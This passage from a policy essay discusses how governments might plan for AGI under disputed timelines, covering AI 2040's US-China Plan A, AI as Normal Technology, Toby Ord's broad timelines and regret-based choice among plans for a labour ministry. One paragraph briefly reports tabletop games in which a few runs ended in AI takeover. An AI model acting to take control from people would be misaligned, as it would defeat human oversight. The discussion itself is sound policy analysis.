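*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, had already set out a method for testing such claims. It challenges people who propose an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. Many proposals run into problems when their supporters try. These stories include the proposed policy from the start, whereas the Government Office for Science's scenarios leave out new British policies.

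This exercise can expose a plan that works only if somebody acts against their own interests. Suppose the ministry wants employers to give six months' notice before they replace staff with AI, so that it can prepare retraining places. An official writes out the first year. In January an accountancy firm gives notice, and by March its best accountants have left and its clients are nervous. A rival gives no notice and describes its own layoffs as a reorganisation. By the summer no firm gives notice, and the ministry learns nothing about the layoffs it most needs to prepare for. Having seen the problem by imagining the rival's choice, officials could try paying firms for early notice, or use payroll records instead.

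In the comments on a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, one contributor counts this weakness against a plan but does not think it rules the plan out, because leaders sometimes act against their interests. Another thinks the test assumes too much rationality, at least of the current US government.

Davidson's essay finds the same weakness in Plan A. Suppose China catches the US cheating. It can destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or join the race and keep them. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here discourage China from enforcing the deal. Enforcement might also mean destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Enforcement would happen only if leaders on both sides stayed convinced for years that a fast race was intolerable.

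Davidson leans towards a different order, in which governments first stop building data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. They could add computing power later if they needed it, whereas nobody would want to destroy it once it existed. The drawbacks are that larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that do not, and that software improvements leak more easily to secret projects. Davidson is unsure which order is safer, but argues that governments should start with the one that is easier to reverse.

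*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a gap at an earlier stage. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. American regulators consider this dangerous but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban. The essay objects that international agreements exist largely to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure, and that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without one. One of the plan's authors replies in the comments that the team debated how much structure to include. He thinks research transparency and the threat of destruction would be a big improvement even without a procedure, and invites critics to propose one.

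Friedman goes further, arguing that a story meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends. The team's tabletop exercises have the same limitation. Only about ten of about 100 games tested Plan A, and those began with an informal agreement between the US and China already in place. They went better on average than the others, though about two ended in an AI takeover. In one, countries limited computing power without making research transparent and learned little about alignment, and then a newly elected administration lifted the limits. The games therefore provide some evidence about what a deal would need to last, but almost none about whether the two countries would make one.

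### Whose future is it?

Backcasting does not help planners choose the goal. Six people signed AI 2040, and even readers who share their fears want different endings. Ngo would hand power to AI more slowly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts the plan would work as written, and hopes that trying it would persuade leaders to shut down development instead. Kokotajlo says the story's ending, in which technology transforms humanity itself, alarmed many readers.

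Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to how much power the plan gives governments. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the US government can already inspect data centres, and that the plan would let the public and other countries see the same things. This answer is reasonable for research but weaker for ordinary use. As the critical essay on the deal points out, most AI use would run on computers that governments could monitor, and only a tiny share would have firm privacy guarantees. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with much more private use and without its ban on publishing the weights of powerful models.

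Planners can also involve more people in setting the conditions. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, spent three years on how the world should govern AGI. Researchers first wrote 22 questions, interviewed about 25 prominent people in the field, and documented the views of another 30 (The Millennium Project, 2023). They then surveyed a much larger group with a "Real-Time Delphi". In a traditional Delphi survey, experts answer a series of questionnaires, each based on the answers to the last. The Real-Time Delphi instead used one questionnaire that stayed open, and people could return as often as they liked to read others' comments and change their own answers (The Millennium Project, 2024).

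According to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), 335 people from 65 countries took part. The study produced 41 potential requirements for governing AGI globally and five models for an international body. The main finding of the interview stage was that no existing model of governance is adequately prepared for AGI, according to the University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*. In the last stage, the researchers wrote five scenarios of how AGI governance could develop by 2035.

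This group is wider than the one that wrote AI 2040, and it included lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as AI experts. But the Millennium Project recruited participants through its own branches and contacts, so they do not represent the world's population, and people who join a survey on governing AGI probably already think that somebody should govern it. A list of 41 requirements also omits the hardest part of a backcast, which is deciding which requirements come first, who would meet them, and what to give up when they conflict.

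Members of the public have had a smaller role. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the UK government's account of its first set of scenarios, includes a public engagement exercise that explored how people saw all five. Asking people to react to futures that experts have written is useful, particularly for finding out what they would refuse to accept, but it does not let them say what they want instead. The labour ministry could ask workers what they want before setting its target, and it might learn that many care more about keeping their income than about a place on a course.

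### Advocacy or analysis?

A normative scenario is a form of advocacy, which is acceptable as long as readers can tell the hopes from the predictions. In AI 2040 they are difficult to tell apart, and Kokotajlo admits to many grey areas. In the story, for example, the US pays foreigners a smaller dividend than its own citizens. The team recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, predicts that Americans would keep more for themselves, and would prefer equal payments in the long run. Someone who read only the story could mistake the unequal payments for a recommendation.

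Ngo calls the result an optimistic forecast, and Krier complains that so much detail can make disputed assumptions look coherent. The team concedes that it could have separated recommendations from predictions better, although it wrote a supplement to do so. It also argues that most AI policy papers avoid making real claims about the future, which makes them harder to criticise. That is a fair defence of writing the story, but it doesn't excuse the confusion. The team could easily have added a margin note beside each event, marking it as a recommendation, a prediction or a concession to politics.

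### When there is too little time

Robinson designed backcasting for changes that take decades, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, which is earlier than the deal in his story. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because a breakthrough could come while the two countries are still negotiating.

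The team's forecasts have since moved to 2027, which leaves even less time. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme to build secure, transparent data centres would take 6 to 18 months. If it began at the end of 2026, it would finish between mid-2027 and mid-2028, possibly after the event it was meant to control. The two governments could act faster by switching off their chips and sending people to check that the chips were cold, but this would also cut off paying customers. A backcast is still useful because it shows which step takes longest and what governments could do if that step isn't finished in time. Companies could start developing monitoring devices now, and the team puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars.

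The opposite error would be serious too. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan should adapt if progress turned out slower than expected. Zvi, who takes the threat seriously, accepts that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that the two sides agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the triggers never to be met. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone could hold both sides to the agreement. An unemployment trigger might also be met too late if companies automated their own research before other people's jobs.

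The labour ministry cannot delay AGI, so it can only change the timing of its own steps. In its backcast from 2036, new teachers start training by January 2034. If the same wave of layoffs came in 2029, the teachers would have to start in January 2027, within weeks of the ministry finishing its plan.

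## Is the arrival date the wrong question?

In the labour ministry's backcast, the date of the layoffs determines when new teachers must start training. The ministry has assumed that this date depends heavily on when AGI arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, think the link is weak because what firms do with AI matters more than what a laboratory can build. Some futures researchers object to asking when AGI will arrive for a different reason. They treat a claim like "AGI will arrive by 2030" mainly as evidence about the people making it now.

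### From the laboratory to the accountant's desk

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 appeared. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet were. Such technologies can transform an economy, but people and institutions shape how that happens. They also mean the word as a prescription, because they want people to treat AI as a tool they can keep under control.

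"AI as Normal Technology" separates four processes that discussions of AI often merge. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and many such decisions add up to diffusion. In accountancy, a model that can prepare a company's accounts would be an invention. A developer would then have to build a product that works with old tax software, a firm would have to test it on real clients, and insurers and courts would have to settle who pays for mistakes. A better model helps with the early steps but does much less to settle who is liable.

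Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, partly because organisations are careful where mistakes are costly. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex tools can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis. The case counts a little against their argument, since hospitals were using the tool despite the fault.

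AI also has to learn many skills on the job. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took over two decades because each round of driving had to be safe enough for real roads. Much of the knowledge in an accountancy firm is unwritten, and privacy rules may stop AI companies from combining what they learn at different firms.

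Organisations are slow to change, too. Electricity raised productivity only once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. An equally long lag after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would end in the early 2060s.

A few historical cases show that slow diffusion is common, but not that it is inevitable. Factories needed new buildings, whereas most accountants already have the computers they would use for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that having access to a product is not the same as using it. After its fast start, ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after its "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels faster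 than earlier technologies, because each new capability reaches everyone at once and people must keep deciding whether to use it.

### Is there a threshold to wait for?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to argue about whether any given system is AGI, and they think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give employers no reason to change their plans.

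The arrival date may be the wrong question partly because AI's abilities are uneven. Suppose an accountant's job consists of five equal tasks, and AI learns to do them well in 2025, 2027, 2029, 2034 and 2045. AI can do most of the job by 2029 and all of it by 2045, but accountants might lose their jobs at some other time. Someone who thinks first of book-keeping will say that AGI is close, while someone who thinks first of a difficult audit will say it is far away. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that something similar happened in 2025, when some commentators called OpenAI's o3 model AGI and others saw only a small improvement.

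They also find fault with every kind of definition. Test scores show too little about useful work, and nobody can easily observe whether a machine understands the world as people do. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" depends on the state of society as well as the machine. For example, AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job if the law forbids it to run trials on people. Which tasks are valuable also changes, because a task becomes cheap once machines do it, and people move on to others.

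A standard of "all tasks" avoids this last problem. If AI can learn any new task as well as people can, and do it more cheaply, people have no other work to move to. If AI did 90% of the work on every set of accounts, and lower prices led clients to order ten times as much accountancy, every accountant would still have a job. No growth in demand could save those jobs if AI did all the work. The standard is coherent and marks a real difference, but much of the upheaval could come before AI meets it, and people might not be able to confirm the date until years later.

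Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, suggested in 2026 that people drop the term AGI and name the specific milestone they expect to change everything, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as humans. People would still argue about dates, but at least the dates would be for the same event.

### Resilience instead of a chokepoint

Narayanan and Kapoor see no decisive threshold, so they don't want governments to organise policy around one. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters.

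In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan compared this approach with nonproliferation in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Nonproliferation tries to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. For nuclear weapons it has been extremely expensive, but governments could partly enforce it because bombs need enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck and that rivals can match the leading models within months. The AI 2040 team disagrees, since its plan depends on governments being able to count and monitor chips.

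Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change. Slow diffusion therefore protects accountants' jobs better than it protects a hospital's computers. Even if their view is right, a cybersecurity agency needs to know when a dangerous capability is coming. They think testing before release could give defenders useful time.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

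One reply to the expectation that change will take decades is Scott Alexander's argument that an AGI could do the work of its own IT department. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra raises a more technical possibility, that AI might learn general skills where data is plentiful and transfer them to work where it is scarce. It would then need much less practice in each kind of business. Narayanan answers that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks.

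AI could plausibly do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting old software and training staff. But it can't change a liability law or oblige an insurer to offer cover. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to AI systems, so that AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. The "should" matters because governments could relax those limits, particularly if they feared falling behind another country.

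Others accept the slow pace but question the label "normal". Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan in 2026, objected that a change on the scale of electricity still seems abnormal even if it takes decades (Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*). The ministry can ignore this objection because its programme depends on the pace of change, not the label.

### What the two camps agree on

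At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years but found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the AI 2027 team to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for Asterisk. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper.

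| Subject | What both camps accept | Narayanan and Kapoor's view | AI 2027 team's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI | AI is a normal technology and spreads gradually | Strong AGI would need slow learning in the real world | Progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research |
| Strong AGI in use within ten years | It would not be a normal technology | Their framework would have failed | More likely than not |
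| Existing benchmarks | AI may outscore experts on most by 2027 or 2028 | High scores reveal little about jobs | Some are important evidence about automated research |
| Simple tasks such as booking a flight | AI may still be unreliable at the end of 2029 | A fix will probably take much longer | A fix will probably come within ten years |

The two camps also agree on many policies. Both want AI companies to be more open about safety, independent auditors to check the companies' systems, and governments to build technical expertise. Both would keep today's AI from controlling critical systems by itself, and both consider rapid, secret self-improvement by AI dangerous.

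The ministry could take the agreement about flights seriously, since even people with short timelines thought AI might remain unreliable at everyday work for years. But both camps also said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and a year later the AI 2027 team had moved its forecasts too early to be consistent with that statement.

On 10 November 2026, the day the AI 2027 team published those forecasts, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities would. But they were now paying more attention to recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had said they wrote little about it because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and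 that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs. The November essay announced a new research organisation, STABL, and put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its agenda.

A date has therefore become relevant to their framework. Narayanan still denies that any event in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work, but his condition gives the ministry a reason to watch for automated AI research.

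### The evidence in 2026

Both camps can cite recent evidence about AI's abilities. In May, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and colleagues complained that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that outsiders could not inspect the code, but they still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

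Their own tests suggest that agents do worse when nobody can easily check the answer. In the first results from Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their findings on open-ended AI research as early evidence from two case studies, so newer models could overturn them quickly. In its study of Anthropic, METR attributed most of a doubling in the company's pace of progress to AI, which points towards faster change. The findings are compatible if AI speeds up coding and experiments while people still choose the questions.

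The two sides also use different measures of adoption. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. If 40% of workers used it, the average user spent half an hour to three and a half hours of a 40-hour week on it.

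The ministry needs to know how quickly those hours are growing. Starting from 2% of working hours, AI use would have to double between four and five times to reach 50%. That would take less than five years if use doubled every year, but about 23 years if it doubled every five years. The ministry can't tell which is closer from the share of people who have tried AI, and even the share of hours doesn't show whether AI is helping workers or replacing them.

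Job figures favoured the slow view in May. Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But such figures could quickly go out of date. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

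### Reading forecasts for what they reveal about the present

In 2014, Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, distinguished three ways studies of the future can guide people, which he called "modes of orientation". If forecasts roughly agree, people can treat them as predictions and choose the best response. If forecasts differ but people can agree on a plausible range, they can use scenarios to look for decisions that work across it.

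Grunwald argued that even when people can't agree on what is plausible, futures studies can still offer what he called hermeneutic orientation, a term borrowed from the interpretation of texts. Analysts ask who produced each picture of the future, what it takes for granted, and which hopes and fears it expresses. They learn about the present and leave open which picture will come true.

Each of these approaches applies to some part of the AI dispute. Next year's chip supply is fairly predictable, and the ministry can write scenarios for how accountancy firms might use AI by 2036. Claims that superintelligence will end poverty or kill everyone are much harder to place in an agreed range, so asking what lies behind them may be more productive than averaging them.

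Sociologists study the effects of such claims in a field called the sociology of expectations. In a 2006 review of this research, Mads Borup and colleagues described how expectations attract money and staff, coordinate organisations that have no formal connection, and turn promises into obligations. A company that tells investors to expect AGI must then hire people and build data centres as if AGI were coming. It may also have reasons to announce that AGI has arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company's valuation, market share and ability to recruit could all depend on the announcement.

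This research also suggests that people who work directly on a technology are often less certain about it than people who depend on its promises. AI only partly fits this pattern, because some of the most confident short timelines come from the heads of the leading laboratories, who are close to the research and also have to raise money for it.

### Four layers of one sentence

Sohail Inayatullah developed causal layered analysis in the 1990s to examine the assumptions beneath statements about the future. An analyst looks at the surface claim, or "litany", then at the systems that produce it, the worldview that makes it seem natural, and the myth or metaphor underneath. At each layer the analyst also looks for an alternative. Here is how the method might apply to "AGI will arrive by 2030".

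| Layer | In "AGI will arrive by 2030" | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | A striking year, with no definition or probability | "By 2036, half of small firms will file accounts without an accountant" |
| Systemic causes | Spending on chips, rivalry between companies and countries, the need to raise money | Liability law, training, the rules of the profession |
| Worldview | Technology drives society, and the most intelligent system gains control | Institutions decide what people do with technology |
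| Myth or metaphor | A powerful stranger arrives | Workers wire up one factory at a time |

The word "arrive" suggests a being that travels under its own power while everyone else waits. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) find another old image in writing about AGI. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher’s Stone", the legendary substance that could turn base metal into gold. People who picture AI in this way are unlikely to ask about practical matters such as liability insurance.

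After reaching the deepest layer, the analyst works back up. If ministry officials picture AI as the wiring of factories instead of the arrival of a stranger, they will ask which firms get connected first, who pays for the work and who maintains it. These questions are more useful for planning a course than "Will it be here by 2030?".

The method has no test for whether an analyst has found the right myth, and two analysts could easily choose different ones. The method also applies equally well to the opposing camp. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats the word "normal" as a rhetorical choice. The comparison with electricity is also a story, and it is reassuring because everybody knows that society survived electrification. Finding a myth beneath each position does not help officials choose between them.

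### When a forecast changes the outcome

Statements about the future can also change it, an effect known as reflexivity. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered the expected pace to a doubling every two years. By the 1990s the chip industry was publishing roadmaps of the materials, machines and designs manufacturers would need each year to maintain that pace. A supplier could see when its customers would want a new machine and knew that its rivals had read the same schedule. Moore's prediction, known as "Moore's Law", had become a target, and it held for as long as it did partly because thousands of firms worked to meet it.

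But the industry could not overcome every physical limit through planning. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, even though the roadmaps had called for much higher speeds.

Expectations about AGI may work in the same way. A prediction that AGI is near attracts investment in chips and researchers, which could bring AGI nearer. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 would be 10% if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast attracts enough investment to add half a point. Publishing a forecast of 40% would then raise the true chance to 30%, and publishing 10% would raise it to 15%. Only a forecast of 20% would match the chance it produces (10 + half of 20). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an exaggerated forecast can make an event more likely and still be too high.

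A forecast can also prompt actions that make it wrong. The AI 2027 team described a race that ends in disaster, partly to persuade people to prevent it. If governments respond by slowing AI development, the predicted dates will prove too early, and critics may cite this as a failure.

Reflexivity also affects how officials should read the evidence. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with predictive value, because it reflects informed bets by people with something to lose. But some investors may have placed those bets because they read forecasts of short timelines. Anyone who cites the investment as support for short timelines would partly be counting the same opinion twice.

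### What motives can't tell us

Knowing who benefits from a claim does not show whether it is true. A company that sells flood barriers profits from forecasts of floods, but those forecasts may still be correct. Stories of imminent AGI could likewise be accurate even if Gary Marcus is right that they help AI companies raise money.

A speaker's interests affect how much a listener can learn from a claim. Suppose an official gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and then hears the head of an AI company predict it. If the head is 90% likely to say this if AGI is coming by then, and 80% likely to say it if it isn't, the official should move only to about 33%. If the head instead said that AGI was not coming by 2030, the official should drop to about 18%, because that statement is twice as likely if AGI isn't coming by then. The predictable statement provides very little evidence, so discovering the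 motive behind it is no reason to fall below 30%.

People can also have motives for believing that AI is an ordinary technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay stays popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting this too. Even if this is right, it doesn't affect how long accountancy firms will take to reorganise.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The ministry will rarely have forecasts from such independent sources. It might hear from a software company that AGI will make accountancy colleges obsolete by 2030, and from the accountants' professional body that no machine can replace an accountant's judgement. Both have something to gain, and officials can use those interests to decide what to check. They could ask the company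 how many of its customers let the software file accounts without human review, and the professional body how many trainees its member firms hired this year.

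## How can one plan while the timelines stay disputed?

The labour ministry must sign its college leases in the spring, and its advisers will still disagree then about when AGI will arrive. Checking the advisers' motives helps officials decide which claims to question, but it does not give them a date for AGI. Officials could combine the advisers' views into one wide probability distribution and choose the plan with the best average result. Or they could look for a robust action without settling on probabilities. A robust action does acceptably well in every future they consider, though it may not be the best choice in any of them.

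### Broad timelines

Toby Ord takes the first approach in "Broad Timelines", his 2026 essay for Forethought. He argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with a wide distribution. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord gives two reasons for keeping a wide range of dates. First, anyone with a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right, even though those people see things more clearly about half the time. Second, many of the experts have wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped so much that Ord thinks simply combining them would be a reasonable choice.

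Inferring a wide distribution from expert disagreement has several weak points. Some experts who seem to disagree are predicting different events, like the computer scientist and the economist who gave the ministry dates of 2030 and 2045. Combining their dates gives a 15-year range for a question on which they may not disagree. Ord is careful to choose one threshold for his own forecast, but the forecasts he cites to support it use several.

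Some public timelines also contain little information. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifts in them often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. If so, company leaders' predictions should not widen anyone's distribution much.

The experts also know more about some questions than others. METR's staff have seen Anthropic's internal data, so they know more than most economists about the speed of AI research there, while economists know more about how firms reorganise. Ord points out that no individual can judge all these fields, which is a good reason to give each group some weight, but not a reason to give them equal weight.

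Averaging forecasts can also put most of the probability at the two extremes. Suppose one adviser gives an 80% chance to AGI by 2030, 15% to the following two decades and 5% to later or never, while another gives the same figures in reverse. Their average is 42.5%, 15% and 42.5%. An official who replaced this with a smooth curve centred on 2038 would plan mainly for the period both advisers consider unlikely.

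Disagreement is a good reason to distrust a narrow range of timelines, but it does not determine how wide the range should be or where most of the probability should go. A wide distribution should also change as evidence arrives. Ord gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Someone who shared his view then has reason to raise that figure now.

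### Preparing for early and late arrival

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but crude emergency measures.

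Ord develops the volcano example in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with 80,000 Hours. If the eruption could come within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan because it has no time to build defences. If the eruption could be ten years away, the town should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the time it has.

Google DeepMind divides its safety work in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including very capable AGI before 2030, so it calls for two kinds of work. One is "anytime" measures, which developers can apply whenever they need them. The other is basic research that could take many years but might make AI much safer.

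Ord also recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into that scenario than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments do far too little of this, but he suspects that so many people who work on AI safety focus on the next few years that they are betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it.

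Ord supports his case for slow work with a simple calculation. He estimates that a new book takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes the book useless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project (1 ÷ 0.8). *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) puts the loss for five-year projects at 20% or even 50%, and a 50% loss raises the threshold to 2. The AI 2027 team puts the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at up to 65%. Even if a slow project lost that much of its expected value, it would otherwise need to be only about three times as valuable as a quick one. Founding an organisation or a field of research can easily meet that threshold, though few projects do.

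The calculation is incomplete because the same effort may achieve more in one future than in another. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends estimating this "leverage" separately from the probability. If early arrival has a 20% chance but each pound spent on it does three times as much good as a pound spent on late arrival, multiplying probability by leverage gives 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 for late arrival, so late arrival still deserves slightly more attention. With five times the leverage, early arrival would score 1.0 and deserve more. People often argue that early arrival has higher leverage because fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of losing control of AI is greater, but as the title suggests, the note does not treat these reasons as conclusive.

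Plans for late arrival also have to suit a world that will have changed by then. Ord observes that 2035 falls in the American presidential term after next. By that time, US limits on chip exports may have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own industry, and double-digit unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. The ministry should therefore be wary of long commitments that depend on today's software suppliers or politics.

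Different people can prepare for different dates. According to Wiblin, Ord wants governments to make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, while individuals specialise. The ministry could have one team write an emergency plan for 2028 and another train the teachers it may need in 2034.

### Comparing plans without agreed probabilities

Suppose the ministry has three plans. It could wait, signing long leases, keeping the three-year accountancy course and responding if jobs disappear. It could act fully now, replacing most long courses with short ones and building every retraining place it might need. Or it could act in stages, signing leases with break clauses, training some extra teachers and drafting the laws for larger schemes, but expanding only when the evidence called for it.

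The losses in this table are invented and use a scale where 100 is the worst outcome. They include both wasted money and harm to workers.

| Plan | AGI by 2030 | Around 2038 | After 2050 or never | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Act fully now | 30 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Act in stages | 45 | 15 | 8 | 15 |

A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any plan would have there. If AGI arrives by 2030, acting fully now has the smallest loss, 30, so waiting has a regret of 70 and staged action a regret of 15. The last column gives each plan's largest regret across the three futures. By this measure staged action is clearly the best, and officials can see this without assigning a probability to any future.

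The choice can depend on how likely each timeline is thought to be. The next table shows the average loss for an official who expects AGI early and for one who expects it late.

| Chance of each future, in the same order | Wait | Act fully now | Act in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 69 | 29.5 | 32.3 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 19 | 34.5 | 13.8 |

The first official should act fully now, although the advantage over staged action is small. The second should act in stages. If both keep the chance of the middle future at 30%, acting fully now is best on average only when the chance of AGI by 2030 is more than about 54%. As with the college lease earlier, they only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

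Staged action does well in the table on the assumption that there will be time for the later stages. If there isn't, and its loss under early arrival is 90 instead of 45, its maximum regret rises to 60. Acting fully now, with a maximum regret of 40, then becomes the most cautious choice, as it does whenever that loss exceeds 70. Even at a loss of 90, the official who expects late arrival would still choose staged action, but its average loss of 18.3 is only slightly lower than that of waiting. Finding out how quickly it could expand therefore matters more to the ministry than getting a better forecast of AGI.

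The rule of choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret comes from the statistician Leonard Savage and has well-known faults. It can give too much weight to a very unlikely disaster, and its result depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose someone proposes closing the colleges at once and spending everything on emergency income support, which would lose nothing if AGI arrived by 2030 and 100 otherwise. Neither official would choose this plan, because its average loss is 40 for the first and 90 for the second. But adding it to the list lowers the smallest possible loss under early arrival to 0, which raises the maximum regret of staged action to 45 while that of acting fully now stays at 40. Officials who followed the rule would therefore switch from staged action to acting fully now because of a plan they had rejected.

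Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret as one of 14 mistakes people make about AGI timelines. He mostly means the regret of feeling like a "chump" for spending years on a project that AI made obsolete, whereas Savage's regret is a calculated difference between outcomes. Minimising either kind can conflict with Ord's advice in the same way, since the official who expects AGI early would do better on average by acting fully now than by choosing the plan with the least regret. Ord is right that officials should use probabilities if they trust them. His objection has less force when they have two sets of probabilities and no good reason to prefer either.

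### Robust decision making

With three plans and three futures, officials can do the arithmetic by hand. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, extend the idea to hundreds, thousands or millions of futures. They argue that any small set of stories about the long term is bound to be wrong, and that a plan based on a best guess can fail when events surprise the planners. Their method is called robust decision making, and in it a group of people and a computer work through the following steps.

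1. People list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they cannot control, the ways they would measure success, and the possible relationships between these.
2. The computer works out how each plan would do in a very large number of futures.
3. It searches for the futures in which the most promising plan has high regret.
4. People change the plan to deal with those futures, often by letting it respond to new information, and run the search again.
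5. They describe the futures in which even the improved plan fails and decide whether to accept that gamble.

The computer analysis does not require a probability for each future. People also don't have to agree on what counts as success, because analysts can test each plan against several sets of values. The method also addresses one of the faults of Savage's rule, which Lempert and colleagues note people can manipulate by lying about the weights they give to different futures. Here, analysts use regret to find weaknesses in the plans, and people make the final choice knowing those weaknesses.

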